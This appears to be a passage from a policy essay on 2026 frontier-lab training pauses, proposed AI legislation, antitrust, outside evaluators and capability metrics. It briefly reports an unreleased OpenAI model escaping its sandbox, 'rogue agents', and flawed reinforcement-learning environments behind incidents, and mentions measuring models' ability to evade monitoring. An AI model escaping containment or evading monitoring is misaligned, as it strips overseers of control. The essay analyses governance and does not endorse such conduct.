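In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. In its November post OpenAI said it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this had hurt its competitive position. The post also argued that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org.

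OpenAI may have given up less by pausing training than it seems, if it could use the idle chips to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September heavy use of the company's Astra models had left it short of computing power, and it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The shortage doesn't show that safety was a pretext, since a model had escaped.

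Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it (quoted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. VandeHei and Allen report that the company had also recently pushed back its release schedule.

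Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection against an outright lie, but a company could still describe a convenient gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

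Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public can't see what goes on there. The paper gives figures on how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The computing figures could help to check a pause, because a lab that had stopped pretraining would have to show how it was using its chips instead, but Anthropic supplies all the figures itself.

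The escape view also requires that all the labs lose when none of them holds back, and there is some evidence that they do. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and a lab earns little from a model it can't sell. One lab's accident can also bring political trouble for the others. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a recent attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, when it announced its slowdown in August, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate at the time.

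However, Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a lab can adopt such practices without waiting for a law. A trap could still explain why a lab asks for a law to slow everyone down, since delaying its own work doesn't attract customers. Altman and Brockman are more positive about competition, which they say drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

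Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to explain why a worried lab might keep going. If the lab thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the lab leads and a 60% chance if a rival does, it would expect stopping alone to make the world more dangerous. This is a coherent reason to ask for a law while continuing to race, but every lab that considers itself the most careful can give the same reason, and at most one of them is right.

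### Fixed costs, small developers and open weights

When Anthropic proposed its framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks made that accusation in November. He called Amodei's requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs whose product is a single family of models. He said the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

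The economics are sound, as the testing laboratory example showed, but the description doesn't match Anthropic's framework. A business that adapts a small model for its own use would fall below the threshold for computing power, and almost certainly below those for revenue and research spending. The idea of such an exemption dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* warned against applying similar standards to technology far below the frontier.

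Sacks's argument is stronger for a developer just above the thresholds. Suppose testing, audits and outside evaluators cost $20 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, and a lab with $600 million would pay 3.3%. A lab with $400 million would pay nothing unless it spent more than $1 billion on research. The rule would therefore cost the most, relative to revenue, for a growing company that had just become a serious competitor.

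Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute the idea that exemptions based on revenue spare them higher compliance costs, although he doesn't say why. One possible reason is that large customers will demand the same paperwork from every supplier. Another is that many startups build on frontier models and would have to wait if the government delayed a release. Frazier adds that high compliance costs can favour incumbents and concentrate power, which is one of the dangers Amodei himself fears.

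Open-weight models make the exemption harder to defend on safety grounds, because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Safety advocates answer Sacks that small open-weight models can be dangerous too. If officials find a danger in a model that runs only on its developer's computers, they can order the developer to switch it off, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A cautious regulator would therefore have to demand more evidence before an open release, which would burden large open-weight developers more than labs that sell access, even if the tests cost both the same.

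Anthropic would gain from such a difference, but if its main aim were to burden rivals, it would have little reason to propose exempting the small ones. The exemption also fits poorly with the view that Anthropic wants to escape a race to the bottom, because an exempt developer could keep undercutting the labs that had to comply. The exemption makes most sense if Anthropic thinks that small developers can't yet build the most dangerous models, or that Congress would never pass a law that covered them.

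Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard nobody can establish capture before Congress acts. Better candidates are cases in which companies helped weaken or stop a rule, such as OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

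### Why the requests came when they did

Pressure on the labs grew during 2026. States had passed their own laws, former researchers published warnings that spread widely, and voters gave control of Congress to a party that wants stricter rules. On the anticipation view, such pressure should lead a company to ask for rules that are milder or more uniform than the ones it fears.

OpenAI's record fits this fairly well, because its interest in binding limits has risen and fallen with the political mood. Altman asked for licences in 2023, when ChatGPT had just alarmed legislators. In 2025, when the new administration opposed an approval process, he called one disastrous and OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. The company returned to the subject of limits after the alarm of summer 2026. The 2023 request is the exception, because no American law was close to passing and a licence would have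 been a strict rule.

Hedging explains Anthropic's requests less well, because a company that was only hedging would have welcomed federal preemption of state laws. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a ban on state AI laws that would have spared it from several of them, and by late November 2026 it wanted states to be free to exceed the federal standard. But the draft bill it gave to Congress in October would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, and Anthropic hardened its position only after critics had seen the draft.

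Anthropic's share offering is another possible reason for the timing. The company filed a draft with the stock market regulator in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and published its framework days later. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's second essay on pacing came less than two weeks after the shares began trading. A reputation for caution may attract customers and some investors. But a law that let officials block models or stop their training would threaten the revenue investors were paying for, so the offering explains a mild request better than the one Amodei made on 30 November.

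Investors' reactions could provide better evidence now that Anthropic's shares trade. If investors expected the proposed law to hurt Anthropic's rivals, its shares should have risen on 30 November and those of Meta and Google should have fallen. If they saw the labs as trapped, all three companies' shares should have risen. But OpenAI and others made proposals on the same day, so even a clear price movement would be hard to attribute to Amodei's essay.

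### Could they slow down without asking?

Sacks's reply to Amodei's first essay on pacing was in the news by the next day. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks saw no need for an approval process or for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel".

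Sacks is right that the two leaders can use a lead of a few months without anyone's permission, and both have since reported using some of theirs. But once the next lab catches up, their restraint no longer slows the frontier. Amodei answers that only a law can make every lab comply. He also rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He says Anthropic would stop, though, if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

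The advice to "agree" is also hard to reconcile with the refusal of a waiver. The consumers who sued in September accuse leading developers of agreeing to hold back a product. Without a waiver, each lab would have to decide alone and would face the payoffs in the two-firm table.

Hanley and Rao nevertheless consider the request for an exemption a ruse, and they set out a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Jakub Pachocki's proposal at OpenAI suggests one way labs could coordinate without an exemption. As Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it, each lab would adopt the same limits on its own. Felstead sees little legal risk in that, but a lab could easily break such a promise.

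The Justice Department accused the carmakers of using joint work on pollution to delay a cheap device. An antitrust exemption for AI labs could protect a similar agreement to hold back safeguards, or one to raise prices, unless officials supervised it. If Congress passed the law Amodei wants, labs would not need an exemption to slow down in compliance with it. They would need one mainly before then, when nobody would be enforcing their agreement in the public interest.

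Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and thinks neither is enough alone. Liability is limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident might do $1 trillion of damage and a lab is worth $100 billion, a lawsuit can make the lab pay for only a tenth of the harm. Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will apply strict liability to software, so a producer can owe compensation even if it was careful. But Europe also regulates AI through its AI Act, so its approach supports using both.

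### Who chooses the overseers

In September Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic and named METR as an example. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to have delayed the share offering. He complains that Amodei wants the government to require practices Anthropic has already adopted, and argues that an industry should not design its own supervision.

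Karpf's most practical objection is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside those employees, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the company or its investors match that pay, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

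The arrangement was tested in the autumn, when METR examined, with a high level of access, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check the conclusions for themselves.

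This doesn't mean Anthropic was hiding a danger. The secrets that would let the public check a lab would also help its competitors, but a government inspector could see them without publishing them. That supports Karpf's view that supervision needs state backing. Amodei's November outline would partly provide that backing, because a company legally required to admit evaluators would find it harder to dismiss one it disliked. Congress would still have to decide who pays the evaluators, who assigns them to labs, and how soon they may work for a company they have inspected.

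The November outline is also partial evidence against the complaint that Anthropic wants only what it already does. The company has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable. The law it proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Mattel, by contrast, asked for toy tests it was already running.

### Rivals abroad

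Amodei estimates that American frontier labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American law delayed each new generation of models by the full 90 days and Chinese labs did not slow down, the delays would use up a six-month lead after two generations and a one-year lead after four.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because American labs could keep doing research with their older models during the wait, and Chinese labs learn partly by training their own systems on the answers of stronger American models, a method called distillation. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks American labs have made distillation harder and that their Chinese rivals are falling behind because of it. If so, the United States can delay longer without losing its lead than the size of that lead suggests, although nobody can measure it precisely.

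Amodei also wants to slow China's labs directly. He supports export controls and, according to Mowshowitz, asks Congress to pass three bills for this purpose. Such restrictions would make it safer for American labs to slow down, which fits the escape view. But they would also hamper Anthropic's foreign competitors whether or not Anthropic slowed down, so its support for them does little to distinguish the escape view from the advantage view.

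A government can instead regulate what foreign companies sell in its market, much as the United States and Britain threatened to shut out foreign banks. But an AI developer has more alternatives than those banks had. It can serve customers elsewhere, or publish a model's weights for download anywhere. A law on sales would apply to a foreign company that wants American business customers, but not to a foreign lab that trains a dangerous model for its own use or its government's. Only an agreement between governments could cover that case, and each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

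### A yardstick the labs supply

A limit on capability needs a measure, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity. Pachocki published the company's scores going back to GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in return but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

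First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. The table compares four OpenAI models by pretraining loss, which is essentially the logarithm of perplexity, and by Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. The figures come from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

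| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The figures also matter for Anthropic's own six-week delay, because if a model can improve this much after pretraining, a lab that postpones only pretraining may still make considerable progress.

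Second, a lab could cheat. Kaplan thinks changes to the training method could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside for the lab. Third, a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

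In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that scores from different labs are hard to compare, partly because models divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one divides the passage into 200 pieces and the other into 250, their average losses per piece are 1.5 and 1.2. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead. Labs would also have to run the test on the same passages, which none of them had used in training.

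The measure is still useful. Two METR employees quoted by Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's figures, and one thought perplexity a much better guide than computing power alone, because labs keep learning to do more with the same number of chips. But a lab has far more reason to distort a score that decides whether it may continue than one it publishes only for information. Large banks had the same kind of incentive under Basel II, and those in Germany underestimated how many borrowers would default.

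Kaplan was assessing a competitor's proposal, so he is not a neutral critic, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 supports his first point. He would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they can be hard to interpret. METR found that much of the evidence on the speed of research at Anthropic could plausibly be read in more than one way.

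### What a regulator can learn from competitors

Rival labs may not expose each other's exaggerations to a regulator. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows why, using a model in which a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology that may do harm. The firms know how good their products would be, but the regulator doesn't. The incumbent already profits from the existing technology, while the other firms earn nothing until the regulator approves the new one. After approval, the firm with the best product takes the whole market.

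The newcomers recommend approval whenever they would win the market, even if the public would be worse off, so the regulator learns little from them. It learns more from the incumbent, which has existing profits to lose and so recommends the new technology only if it would win the new market and earn more than it does now. But the incumbent's chance of winning falls from one in two with two equally promising firms to one in ten with ten. As more firms compete, it recommends even good technology less often, and a regulator who cares mainly about avoiding harm ends up approving almost nothing.

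Callander and Li illustrate this with FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant radio company, told the American regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing stations and with television. The regulator could not test these claims and restricted FM, which delayed its spread by well over a decade. A lab that warns about its competitors' models could be sincere or doing what RCA did. A lab's warning about its own unreleased model is more credible, because the lab loses sales if officials believe it.

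The frontier labs don't match Callander and Li's model exactly. There is no single incumbent, because several labs already sell AI and all hope to win the next round. Callander and Li also assume that firms can only make claims, and say their model does not apply when firms can give the regulator hard evidence about outcomes. For AI, that evidence would have to come from tests. A regulator that relies on the labs' descriptions of their own systems has the problem Callander and Li describe, and adding more labs doesn't solve it. The regulator would depend much less on what the labs tell it if its own staff could run the tests.
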